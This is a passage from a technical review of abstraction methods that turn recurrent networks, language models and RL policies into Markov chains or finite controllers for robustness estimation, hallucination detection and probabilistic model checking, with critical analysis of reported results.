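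This comparison favours the probabilistic automaton because its input is the sequence of clusters produced when the network processes the text, whereas an automaton from L* has only the input string. The network's label depends only on its last hidden vector, so the last cluster alone may predict the label well. A baseline using only that cluster would have been informative, but the paper doesn't include one.

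Dong and colleagues also used the automaton to detect adversarial texts. They divided the probability of reaching the network's chosen label by the probability of reaching any other label, and expected a lower ratio for adversarial texts because these usually lie close to the network's decision boundary. With two clusters, the AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.77. With eight or ten, it was about 0.85 for Rotten Tomatoes and 0.92 to 0.93 for IMDB. The network's own confidence is also lower near the boundary, so it might detect the same texts, but the paper doesn't report how well that would work.

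### Estimating robustness one word at a time

*Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020) builds a Markov decision process in which each action is a group of synonyms that the network might read next. It labels each state-action pair with a robustness score, the probability that the network's output stays the same if a random synonym replaces the word. Suppose the word is "that" and the replacement is equally likely to be "the", "that" or "this". If two of the three give the original output, the robustness is 2/3.

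Marble begins with a single abstract state containing every hidden vector. If the robustness scores of the vectors in a state differ too much from their average, the tool splits the vectors into two clusters by score and trains a classifier to separate the clusters. It repeats this until the error is below a chosen threshold. The partition therefore depends on robustness, a property the analyst cares about, which seems a better basis than a grid of equal intervals.

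Du and colleagues tested the scores by attacking networks that classify text. They replaced one word in each text with a random synonym and recorded how often the network's final answer changed. The table gives averages for the LSTM networks over several settings.

| Data | Least robust word | Random word | Most robust word |
|---|---|---|---|
| News titles | 20.1% | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| Toxic comments | 9.4% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
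| IMDB reviews | 3.8% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The scores identify vulnerable words. On the news titles, Marble also did better than POPQORN, a tool that computes guaranteed bounds on robustness. Attacks succeeded 14.9% of the time on the word POPQORN rated least robust and 10.0% of the time on the word it rated most robust. POPQORN finished on only 42 sentences, so this comparison is small.

Marble took 0.03 seconds per news title and POPQORN took 52.8 minutes, but Marble gives an estimate without a guarantee. A fairer comparison would be with running the network once for each synonym from the same hidden vector, which gives the exact score and could be fast when the groups of synonyms are small. The paper doesn't time this method.

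Marble's definition of robustness also covers the effect of a changed word $k$ steps later, and computing that effect would require the transition probabilities. But all the experiments use $k=0$, where the score is just the label of the current state and action, so they don't test the transitions either. Du and colleagues leave larger values of $k$ to future work.

### How much depends on the size of the cells

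A coarse partition averages over hidden vectors that behave differently. In an example from the *Marble* paper, three hidden vectors share a state, and their probabilities of leading the network to output 1 after a random synonym are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The state is labeled with the average, 5/9, which is wrong for all three. Splitting off the third vector makes every label exact but leaves fewer observations for each new state.

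DeepStellar's results show that performance can change sharply with the grid. The speech columns cover the larger DeepSpeech network, and the last column covers the digit LSTM under the first attack method.

| $k$, $m$ | Cells visited, speech | Different moves, speech | AUROC from states, speech | AUROC from moves, speech | AUROC from states, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 10 | 88 | 1,067 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
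| 3, 10 | 595 | 13,643 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 3, 20 | 3,811 | 179,925 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 3, 80 | 183,724 | 18.4 million | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 6, 40 | 15.8 million | 38.3 million | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The setting that worked best for digits was no better than chance for speech. This is probably because two recordings almost never visit the same cell when cells are very small, so every pair has a similarity close to zero whether or not one of them is adversarial. On the finest grid, each visited cell has an average of only 2.4 different recorded successors, and most of the grid's transition probabilities must be estimated from very few observations.

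The best grid also depends on the purpose. For the same speech recogniser, the grid with $k=6$ and $m=10$ gave the strongest rank correlation between state similarity and small changes in the transcript (−0.54), but its AUROC for detecting attacks was only 0.76.

Marble's experiments measure how many transitions in new data are missing from the model. The table gives the finest and coarsest of the three settings the paper reports for each LSTM network.

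| Data | Setting | Abstract states | Transitions missing | Error on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News titles | fine | 1,158 | 45% | 0.04 |
| News titles | coarse | 447 | 33% | 0.07 |
| Toxic comments | fine | 3,577 | 14% | 0.01 |
| Toxic comments | coarse | 973 | 8% | 0.01 |
| IMDB reviews | fine | 13,494 | 25% | 0.02 |
| IMDB reviews | coarse | 3,541 | 17% | 0.03 |

The fine models estimate robustness a little more accurately but omit more of the network's behavior on new texts. When Du and colleagues split states at random instead of by robustness, the models were larger and missed up to 57% of transitions. A missing transition may matter little for a score that uses only the current state, but it matters a great deal for a reachability probability because a model checker treats that transition as impossible.

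More clusters do not reliably improve fidelity either. Dong and colleagues found that fidelity generally rose as the number of clusters increased from two to ten, but for IMDB it sometimes fell as the number of states grew. The AUROC for adversarial texts had no clear relation to fidelity, so choosing the number of clusters to improve one measure won't necessarily improve the other.

### Whether anyone tested the chain itself

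None of the three studies directly tests whether its final model has the Markov property. Dong and colleagues come closest, because AAlergia compares what follows different histories before merging them. But it does so on the training data, and they don't use new texts to check the finished automaton for dependence on earlier states.

They are also the only ones to compute a reachability probability and compare the result with the network. In one example, the automaton reaches *positive* with probability 0.85 and *negative* with probability 0.15, so it predicts *positive*. The comparison uses only which label is more probable, so replacing 0.85 with 0.55 would not change the fidelity. A calibration check against the network's labels would test the probability itself. The calculation also allows the automaton to pass through more clusters before it reaches a label, although the network has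 already read the last word.

No study checks a time-bounded PCTL property against the network, although the data to do so were available. For instance, an analyst could use DeepStellar's chain to compute the probability that a recording enters a certain cell within 20 steps, then compare it with the share of new recordings that do. Du and colleagues describe their chain as an over-approximation of only the observed traces. New inputs can cause transitions that the training data never caused, so an upper bound computed on the chain is not an upper bound for the network.

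All these systems are recurrent networks from before 2025, and later work has mostly applied the approach to new problems. Song and colleagues list DeepMemory, which uses Markov models to study what recurrent networks memorise and the privacy risks this creates, and RNNRepair, which uses a finite model to correct a network's errors. Their own work applies the approach to language models.

In *DeepCover*, Golshanrad and Faghih (2024) use k-means to group hidden vectors into states because, they argue, projection and a fixed grid lose patterns in the vectors. They then train a decision-tree model on these states to predict the network's mistakes, with an AUROC above 0.80 on handwritten digits and spoken commands. They choose the number of states partly by purity, which does not depend on the transition probabilities.

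## Hidden-state chains for detecting false and unsafe outputs

DeepStellar could treat a recurrent network's hidden vector as its state, but a transformer's hidden vector is not a complete state because attention also reads earlier tokens. For example, if a prompt tells a language model to end its answer with the code 7F3, the hidden vector halfway through the answer might be almost the same as it would be for the code 9K1. The last tokens will still differ, because attention can retrieve the code from the prompt at the end. A chain built on one vector per token therefore loses information even before a grid divides the vectors into discrete states.

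LUNA (2023) and PoLLMgraph (2024), two papers with overlapping authors, applied the partition method to transformers anyway. Both use the finite model to classify answers or inputs as normal or abnormal, a task that may not require a complete state.

### Truth labels on abstract states

Song and colleagues' LUNA framework joins the outputs of all of a language model's decoder blocks into one vector per token. Principal component analysis reduces this vector to 3 to 10 dimensions if the states are grid cells, or 512 to 2,048 if they are clusters. The grid version can also define a state as the last two or three cells, which gives the chain a little memory. LUNA then counts transitions to build a DTMC, or fits an HMM with 100 to 400 hidden states. Song and colleagues tried 180 combinations of these settings.

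The method then labels each abstract state with the average truth score of its hidden vectors, where each vector takes the score of the answer it comes from. For TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, a fine-tuned GPT-3 model scores the answers. Generated code counts as true if it passes all its tests, and GPT-3.5 judges whether summaries of code are true.

In one example, an answer from a language model states that water vapor is denser than air. LUNA flags the answer because the labels along it average 0.04. The label at the word "denser" is 0.01. The labels come from whole answers, so this value shows only that answers passing through this state were mostly false, wherever their errors occurred. That is not enough to support Song and colleagues' interpretation that the model goes wrong at "denser".

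LUNA scores unusual inputs by averaging the probabilities of the transitions they cause. Song and colleagues tested this on film-review sentences rewritten in styles such as Shakespeare's, and on adversarial inputs with altered words. None of the tasks tests whether an output is harmful, so the safety evidence is limited to attacks on the input.

| Task | Language model | Mean AUROC | Best AUROC | Settings with a significant difference |
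|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual style | Alpaca-7b | 0.55 | 0.65 | 51% |
| Unusual style | Llama2-7b | 0.63 | 0.85 | 50% |
| Adversarial input | Alpaca-7b | 0.59 | 0.83 | 51% |
| Adversarial input | Llama2-7b | 0.62 | 0.80 | 51% |
| TruthfulQA | Alpaca-7b | 0.67 | 0.71 | 20% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama2-7b | 0.64 | 0.69 | 33% |
| HumanEval (code) | CodeLlama-13b | 0.69 | 0.90 | 64% |
| MBPP (code) | CodeLlama-13b | 0.67 | 0.73 | 49% |
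| CodeSearchNet (summaries) | CodeLlama-13b | 0.66 | 0.70 | 36% |
| TL-CodeSum (summaries) | CodeLlama-13b | 0.70 | 0.74 | 35% |

The last column gives the share of settings in which transition probabilities differed significantly between normal and abnormal data. The means cover only those settings, so the mean of 0.67 for Alpaca on TruthfulQA excludes four-fifths of the settings. The best values are the highest of many attempts, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its 0.90 is especially likely to be partly due to luck. The means are better than chance but too weak for most uses.

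The best setting for detecting adversarial inputs on Alpaca used a grid with over a hundred billion cells, but the dataset contains only 11,484 short texts. Nearly all the cells must be empty, and few of the others can have enough visits to estimate transition probabilities reliably. The score probably measures little more than whether an input repeats transitions from the training data. That can reveal an unusual input, but it doesn't model what the network does next.

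Song and colleagues also looked for measures that predict which settings detect well. Preciseness, which compares each vector's label with the average label of its state, had correlations with AUROC between 0.81 and 1.00. In two cases, the two measures ranked the settings identically. Such a close match suggests that preciseness is nearly the same measurement as AUROC, so it is little help in choosing a setting before seeing the detection results.

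### One chain for true answers and one for false

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PoLLMgraph*, present a detector of the same name that makes the transitions part of the test for false answers. By default it keeps 1,024 principal components and groups the vectors into 250 clusters, so an answer becomes a sequence of abstract states $o_1, \dots, o_n$. Let $y$ be 1 for a false answer ("hallucination" in this literature) and 0 for a true one. The Markov version estimates a separate chain for each label and computes

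$$\Pr(o_{1:n}, y) = \Pr(y)\,\Pr(o_1 \mid y)\prod_{t=2}^{n}\Pr(o_t \mid o_{t-1}, y).$$

Dividing the value for $y=1$ by the sum of the two values gives the probability that the answer is false.

For example, suppose that in true answers, state A is followed by A with probability 0.9 and by B with probability 0.1, and that in false answers these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. A new answer follows the path A, A, B. Starting from A, this path has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under the chain for true answers and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 under the chain for false ones. If true and false answers are equally common and equally likely to start in A, the probability that the new answer is false is 0.24/(0.09 + 0.24), or about 73%.

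The HMM version of PoLLMgraph adds 100 hidden states that emit the abstract states. It fits a single HMM without using the labels, finds the most likely hidden path for each labelled answer, and counts how often each hidden state occurs in true and in false answers.

Zhu and colleagues tested both versions on TruthfulQA and on the question-answering part of HaluEval, which has 10,000 questions. A fine-tuned GPT-3 model again labeled the answers, so "false" here means that this model judged the answer false. The table compares the cluster-based versions to a small neural network that reads only the last layer's vector at the last token.

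| Dataset | Language model | Single-vector probe | Markov chain | HMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama-13B | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | Alpaca-13B | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | Vicuna-13B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama2-13B | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| HaluEval | Llama-13B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| HaluEval | Alpaca-13B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| HaluEval | Vicuna-13B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
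| HaluEval | Llama2-13B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The HMM clearly performs best in every comparison. The Markov chain beats the probe by 0.05 to 0.09 on TruthfulQA but barely differs from it on HaluEval. Zhu and colleagues write that all their versions outperform the other methods that use hidden vectors, but their figures don't fully support this.

PoLLMgraph needs few labels. On TruthfulQA with Alpaca-13B, it reached an AUROC of 0.85 using 82 labelled answers, a tenth of the dataset, compared with 0.67 for the single-vector probe. With three quarters of the dataset, PoLLMgraph reached 0.89 and the probe 0.84, so the gap shrank from 0.18 to 0.05.

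### What the order of the states adds

Zhu and colleagues credit PoLLMgraph's results to its use of temporal information, but the formula for the HMM score points elsewhere. To simplify the calculation, they replace $\Pr(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, y)$, the probability of a hidden state given the one before it, with $\Pr(s_t \mid y)$. Summing over the hidden states then gives

$$\Pr(y \mid o_{1:n}) \propto \Pr(y)\prod_{t=1}^{n} q_y(o_t), \qquad q_y(o) = \sum_{s}\Pr(s \mid y)\,\Pr(o \mid s).$$

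This score is a product with one factor per token, and no factor depends on its neighbours, so shuffling an answer's abstract states would not change the score. As written, the best version of PoLLMgraph therefore treats an answer as a bag of states, much as LUNA does when it averages truth labels. Order can still affect the score indirectly, because the fitting algorithm uses it to define the hidden states.

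The Markov chain, which does score transitions, performs much worse. One likely reason is a shortage of data. With 250 states, each chain has 62,250 free transition probabilities. If the 82 labelled answers had 30 tokens each, they would contain only about 2,400 transitions, split between two chains. Once the HMM has been fitted, its score has only 99 free parameters per label. A chain with more data or fewer states might do better, so these results don't show that order is useless.

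The comparison with the single-vector probe doesn't settle the question either, because the probe uses only one token's hidden vector, while PoLLMgraph uses the whole sequence. A fairer baseline would average the hidden vectors over the whole answer, or count abstract states without an HMM. The simplest test would be to shuffle the states within each answer and score it again with the Markov chain. If the AUROC stayed the same, that would mean the transitions add nothing. Zhu and colleagues report none of these comparisons.

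In LUNA's experiments, the two kinds of model ranked in the opposite order. For every task, all five of the best settings used a DTMC rather than an HMM. Song and colleagues suspect that building hidden states on top of abstract ones loses too much information. The two systems also score answers by different rules, so the disagreement may be due more to the rules than to the models.

### New topics, datasets and languages

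PoLLMgraph's highest scores come from tests on the same topics as its labelled answers. When Zhu and colleagues took labels from only a quarter of TruthfulQA's categories, the AUROC fell from 0.83–0.88 to 0.71–0.74. An HMM trained on HaluEval scored 0.74–0.77 on TruthfulQA, and one trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.64–0.72 on HaluEval. The comparison probes did worse in both cross-dataset tests.

PoLLMgraph flagged true answers about watermelon seeds and Napoleon's height as false, and it accepted the statement that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. Zhu and colleagues noticed that it tends to flag unusual combinations of words. This suggests that it reacts partly to unfamiliar subjects, which would make it do well on topics similar to its training data and badly on others.

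Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, reports that single-vector probes transfer much better between languages. Singh trained linear probes on three language models' answers to questions in Hindi or English, then tested them on Hinglish, a mixture of the two. The AUROC was between 0.876 and 0.991, and probes trained on Hindi transferred better than those trained on English in every case.

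These figures are less reliable than they look. The Hinglish questions are synthetic, made by substituting English words from a dictionary into Hindi questions. An answer counts as correct if it shares enough words with a reference answer, so a correct answer in the wrong language would count as false. The probe may therefore partly detect which language the model chose. By this measure, Mistral answered under 1% of the 2,242 Hinglish questions correctly, so the score of 0.991 for Mistral depends on at most 22 correct answers. Singh also cites an earlier finding by Orgad and colleagues that probes transfer poorly between datasets that require different skills, which fits PoLLMgraph's losses better.

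### What hidden states add to the visible output

Anyone running a detector can also see the answer and often its token probabilities. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much hidden states add to this information. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. One task is multiple choice. In the other, which is open-ended, the model recalls the catalogue identifier of a weakness or attack technique, and an answer is wrong if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist.

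The researchers' baseline combines five kinds of output-side information: which answer the model gave, the answer's length and format, its text, the prompt, and the token probabilities together with the agreement between repeated answers. A logistic regression on each kind produces a score, and another regression combines the scores. They then add a sixth score from a hidden vector about 70% of the way through the layers.

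| Task | Language model | Output side only | Hidden state only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Open-ended | Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice | Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| Multiple choice, with full response text | Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

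All these gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. The last row includes the explanation that Llama writes with its chosen letter, and adding that text alone reduces the apparent benefit of hidden states by a third. On the open-ended task, a hidden-state detector reaches an AUROC of 0.944 but adds almost nothing for someone who can already read the answer.

The gain there is small partly because there is little room for improvement. Knowing only which identifier Qwen wrote gives an AUROC of 0.983, since the same identifiers can appear in the training and test data. Hidden states close about 14% of the remaining gap to a perfect score for Llama on the open-ended task and 17% on multiple choice with the full text, so the two tasks are quite similar by that measure.

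Li and colleagues tested single vectors and averages of vectors, so their results don't show how much a chain would add. A multiple-choice answer is often a single letter, which leaves no sequence of states to analyse. A chain is most likely to help with long answers, where an error can develop over many sentences, but this experiment doesn't cover them.

The AUROC values for LUNA and PoLLMgraph measure how well each method works alone, not how much it adds to other methods. Zhu and colleagues compared PoLLMgraph with output-side methods one at a time and never added it to a combination of them. One of those methods, RV(QG), needs only text and scored 0.69 to 0.76 on TruthfulQA, about the same as PoLLMgraph's Markov chain. The HMM version of PoLLMgraph scored well above both, so it is the one worth adding to a strong baseline to see how much of its advantage remains.

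### Regimes in reasoning models

Harrasse and colleagues, writing in July 2026, take the order of states much more seriously. They study long written reasoning and use one hidden vector per sentence, taken at the sentence's last token from a single layer. An encoder trained to place neighbouring sentences close together compresses it to a short vector $z_t$. Their model, a switching dynamical system, has a small number of regimes, each with its own linear rule for the next vector:

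$$z_{t+1} = A_{s_t} z_t + b_{s_t} + \text{noise}.$$

The regime $s_t$ follows a first-order Markov chain. The experiments compared four language models with versions trained to reason, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems and one general test.

They report that training for reasoning makes the transition matrix more structured, and they call this their most consistent finding. They measure structure as the average total variation distance between each row of the matrix and a uniform row. If staying in the current regime is the only transition more likely than under a uniform row, this distance is exactly $p - 1/K$, where $p$ is the probability of staying and $K$ is the number of regimes. The table shows the results of applying this formula to their averages, using their effective number of regimes for $K$.

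| Model | Regimes | Probability of staying | Distance reported | $p - 1/K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, base | 4.60 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama-8B, reasoning | 4.65 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B, base | 2.60 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 5.30 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B, base | 3.00 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-14B, reasoning | 5.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 5.25 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
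| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 5.59 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The formula matches every reported distance to within 0.02. The increase in structure therefore seems to consist of more regimes in some models and longer stays in others, with no sign that moves between regimes follow a more distinctive pattern.

Harrasse and colleagues also tested whether the regimes form a first-order Markov chain, which few studies of hidden states check. Their two-step Chapman–Kolmogorov errors were mostly lower than for shuffled sequences, but shuffled sequences are a poor control because they are Markov chains too. Persistence also lowers the score automatically, because the score divides the error by the size of the two-step transition table, which grows with persistence. With five equally common regimes, that size is 1 for a shuffled sequence and about 1.5 for one that stays in the same regime 80% of the time, so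 the same absolute error gives a score a third lower. A better test would check whether the real error is larger than the error for sequences generated from the fitted chain.

The other test compares first-order and second-order chains by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. The first-order chain had the better BIC in the large majority of runs with reasoning models. With five regimes, however, the second-order chain has 80 more free probabilities, so for 10,000 transitions it has the better BIC only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than 0.037 per transition.

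Suppose every regime lasts exactly eight sentences. The length of each stay is then perfectly predictable, so the regimes depart strongly from a first-order chain. But a second-order chain uses only the last two labels, which show only whether the current regime has just begun. This improves the log-likelihood by about 0.018 per transition, and BIC would still choose the first-order chain.

In a more informative shuffling experiment, Harrasse and colleagues put the sentences in random order before fitting. The regimes then predicted the next vector worse than a single linear rule did, so the regimes do capture something about sentence order. With the sentences in the correct order, the share of variance explained was 0.04 to 0.12 higher with the regimes than with the linear rule on two of the mathematics sets. In all six comparisons on these sets, the gain was larger for the base model than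 for the reasoning model, which fits poorly with the claim that training for reasoning creates the richer regimes.

PrefixGuard uses the regimes to pick out promising lines of reasoning. It writes four partial solutions and continues the one with the best score. It was more accurate in 11 of 12 settings than self-consistency, which generates several answers and takes a vote. The average gain over all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. The score combines the likelihood of the transitions with several other quantities, including the share of sentences in regimes associated with failure. That share doesn't depend on the order of the regimes, so we can't tell from the overall gain how much the transitions contribute.

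### From a detector to a verified model

Suppose an analyst takes a chain labelled by LUNA's method, marks the states with the lowest truth labels as *false*, and uses a model checker to compute the probability that an answer reaches one. True answers pass through these states too. If a true answer enters one on 5% of its tokens, independently each time, a 40-token answer has an 87% chance of entering at least one. The reachability probability would therefore be close to 1 even for a language model that never said anything false. LUNA's detector avoids this problem by averaging over the whole answer, but a query about reaching a state can't express that average, which is a property of the finished text.

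Better labels alone would not give a verified bound, because the chain's transition probabilities would also have to be close to the language model's after every possible context. AUROC doesn't measure this closeness.

A detector can still have its own PAC guarantee on the share of false answers it misses. This guarantee requires a fixed threshold and a random sample of fresh false answers with reliable labels, but no Markov assumption or finite model. It does not cover how often the language model produces false answers, and it no longer holds when the topics change. PoLLMgraph lost much of its accuracy when the topics changed.

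## Policies checked together with a known environment

A chain built from recorded hidden vectors has to represent both the network and whatever produces its inputs. If an exact model of the environment already exists, as it does for many planning problems, the analyst only has to make the policy finite.

The usual environment model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation at each step instead of the state. Different states can produce the same observation, so a good policy often needs memory. A finite-state controller provides this memory as a fixed set of nodes. The current node and observation determine the probability of each action, and a second rule determines the next node.

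### Combining the controller with the environment

Suppose the environment is in state $s$, which produces observation $z$, and the controller is in node $n$. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of the next pair as

$$P(s',n' \mid s,n) = \eta(n' \mid n,z)\sum_a \delta(a \mid n,z)\,T(s' \mid s,a),$$

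where $\delta$ gives the controller's action probabilities, $\eta$ its memory updates and $T$ the environment's transitions. The pair $(s,n)$ contains everything that affects the next pair, so the result is exactly a Markov chain, with no partition that could fail to be lumpable. It has at most as many states as the number of environment states times the number of nodes.

For example, suppose a coding agent has to delete a folder but should back it up first. The environment has three states: *no backup*, *backup* and *deleted*. The backup command works 90% of the time and prints nothing, so the agent can't tell the first two states apart. A controller with two nodes runs the backup command in node 1, moves to node 2 and deletes the folder there. Four of the six pairs are reachable:

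| Environment state, node | Action | Next pair |
|---|---|---|
| *no backup*, 1 | back up | *backup*, 2 (0.9) or *no backup*, 2 (0.1) |
| *no backup*, 2 | delete | *deleted*, 2 |
| *backup*, 2 | delete | *deleted*, 2 |
| *deleted*, 2 | none | *deleted*, 2 |

The query `P=? [ !"backup" U "deleted" ]` gives the probability that the agent deletes the folder before a backup exists, which is 0.1. Adding a third node in which the agent runs the backup command again would reduce this probability to 0.01.

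A controller with one node has to behave the same way at every step. If it deletes with probability $q$ each time, the risk $x$ satisfies $x = q + 0.1(1-q)x$. With $q = 1/11$ the risk is again 0.1, so random choice can replace some memory, but the agent takes 11 steps on average instead of two.

*Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) notes that finding an optimal policy for a POMDP is undecidable when there is no limit on the number of steps, while checking a fixed finite-memory policy takes polynomial time. The paper therefore uses a recurrent network to propose a policy and a model checker to evaluate it.

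### From a recurrent network to a controller

To train the network, Carr and colleagues solve the underlying MDP, in which the agent sees the full state. They generate runs with that solution, hide the states and train the network to predict the action from the observations. In their 2019 method, an analyst designs the memory update by hand instead of extracting the network's own memory. For example, the update may move to the next memory node whenever an observation repeats. The program queries the network for an action distribution at every combination of node and observation.

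*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) instead obtains the memory update from the network. It adapts the quantised bottleneck from *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus), the method that recovered most of the Tomita grammars. An added component compresses the hidden vector to $B$ numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1, which gives at most 9 nodes when $B = 2$ and 27 when $B = 3$. The program then runs the modified network in the POMDP and records which node follows each combination of node, action and observation.

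Sampling error in these recordings doesn't affect the guarantee. A badly sampled table gives a different and perhaps worse controller, but the model checker still computes that controller's risk exactly. In a chain estimated from logs, the same errors would make the computed risk wrong.

If the controller fails the specification, the model checker identifies the critical states, those from which the probability of failure is too high. The program then has to decide whether to give the controller more nodes or the network more training. It does this by measuring the entropy of the controller's choices in the critical states, on a scale from 0 for a fixed action to 1 for a uniformly random one. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, the journal version of this work, treat high entropy as a sign that the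 network hasn't learned what to do there, so the program generates new training runs that start in those states. If the entropy is low, the network has a clear preference and the program adds nodes. (One passage of the 2020 paper states this rule the wrong way round.)

In their small example, three states look identical to the agent, which must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always chooses *up* succeeds with probability 1/3. Its entropy is zero, so the program adds a node, and a controller that alternates between *up* and *down* meets the requirement. The rule is only a heuristic, because random choice is sometimes the best a controller with few nodes can do.

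Later work makes the extraction independent of the network's architecture. Hudák and colleagues train the network by reinforcement learning, record its observations and actions, and fit a controller to the recordings. One method uses a version of the Alergia algorithm, which merges histories with similar futures. The other trains a second network with a discrete memory to imitate the original network. They report that their system outperforms leading POMDP solvers on problems with large state spaces.

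Analysts also use extracted controllers to explain how a network makes decisions, but this use is less reliable. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, object to the usual practice of minimising the machine first, because this can merge nodes with different meanings. Two nodes may lead to the same actions for different reasons, such as waiting for a door to open and waiting for an opponent to move. Merging nodes with equivalent actions does not change the risk, so the objection applies to explanation but not to verification.

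### Results against POMDP solvers

The 2020 experiments used grid worlds in which the agent moves in four directions. In Maze and Grid, it must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. In Navigation, it must reach a target without hitting fixed or moving obstacles. The solvers PRISM-POMDP and SolvePOMDP search directly for a near-optimal policy. The table shows selected results, with times in seconds in brackets.

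| Problem | States | Nodes extracted | Extracted controller | Hand-designed memory | PRISM-POMDP | SolvePOMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze(5), cost | 23 | 3 | 13.29 (160) | 14.40 (68) | 13.00 (4,111) | 12.04 (134) |
| Maze(10), cost | 38 | 5 | 23.02 (210) | 100.21 (158) | out of memory | out of memory |
| Grid(5), cost | 25 | 9 | 5.91 (250) | 6.62 (91) | out of memory | 5.42 (2) |
| Grid(25), cost | 625 | 16 | 35.32 (6,514) | 531.05 (622) | out of memory | out of memory |
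| Navigation(4), success | 256 | 8 | 0.92 (160) | 0.92 (80) | 0.93 (1,035) | not applicable |
| Navigation(20), success | 160,000 | 9 | 0.98 (8,173) | 0.96 (7,068) | out of memory | not applicable |

On small problems a solver can be faster and find a better policy. SolvePOMDP took two seconds to find a lower-cost policy for Grid(5). The extracted controller's cost is 10% higher than SolvePOMDP's on Maze(5) and 9% higher on Grid(5), although Carr and colleagues claim that their controllers are within 2% of the optimum. The extraction method is most useful on problems that are too large for the solvers, where nobody knows how far its controllers are from the optimum. Extracted memory did much better than hand-designed memory on Maze(10) and Grid(25), which shows that the network had learned something useful about what to remember.

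The hand-designed version had already handled a Navigation problem with about 4 million states, where the controller succeeded with probability 0.95 after seven hours of computation. On Navigation(10), the probability of success rose from 0.79 with one memory node to 0.85 with four, then fell to 0.81 with eight. The journal version reports that extra nodes generally raise this probability, but that the gains become small after a certain point while verification takes longer.

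The method was weaker on RockSample, where the agent can check a rock before deciding what to do with it. On the largest version, the controller scored 20.32 and a standard solver scored 21.64, although the solver took almost six hours and the network took 14 minutes. Carr and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the training data, which never includes the checking action. This is probably because the policy that generates the data sees the full state and so does not need to check. Training on such a policy can therefore fail to teach an agent to gather information, which matters for any task where it is safer to check before acting.

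### Which system the guarantee covers

The model checker's result is about the extracted controller. If engineers deploy that controller instead of the network, the result applies to the system they are running, as far as the environment model is correct. Kolen allowed this exception for engineers who train a network only to design a finite machine. How closely the controller matches the network then affects only how well the controller performs.

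The guarantee doesn't apply to the original network if engineers deploy it, as Carr and colleagues say. In the backup example, suppose the network deletes the folder at the first step in 5% of runs, and the extraction rounds this probability down to zero. The controller's risk is exactly 0.1, but the network's is $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.145$.

The guarantee would carry over to the network, with a small added error per step, if an analyst could prove that the controller and the network have nearly the same action probabilities after every history. But extraction was meant to avoid such proofs about the network. Hudák and colleagues note that one can compute a controller's value but can generally only estimate a recurrent policy's value by simulating it. Simulation gives a statistical bound on the network's own risk from a fixed starting point, so it is simpler for anyone who intends to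 keep the network. MOSAIC and policy predicate abstraction also give bounds for the network itself, but only for small networks.

Deploying the controller doesn't remove errors in the environment model. If backups fail 20% of the time instead of 10%, the controller's real risk is 0.2. In their survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) point out that such proofs apply to the model, not to the actual system. A partial remedy is to check the controller against several models at once. Hudák and colleagues search for a controller with the best worst-case result over a finite set of POMDPs. Their program repeatedly finds the POMDP on which the current controller does worst, adds it to the training set and extracts a new controller. The guarantee covers the real environment if one of the POMDPs in the finite set describes it correctly.

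### Language models that see only the current state

A language model can also serve as the policy in a known environment. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, do this for tasks written as MDPs. Their program turns the current state into a prompt, sends it to the language model and reads an action from the reply. It then adds the states that can follow this action and repeats this for each new state. When no new states remain, the Storm model checker computes the probability of failure.

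This construction is exact because the language model has no memory and its random seed is fixed. The prompt contains only the description of the current state, so the same state always gives the same action. One query per state therefore records the whole policy, and the program doesn't have to abstract the network.

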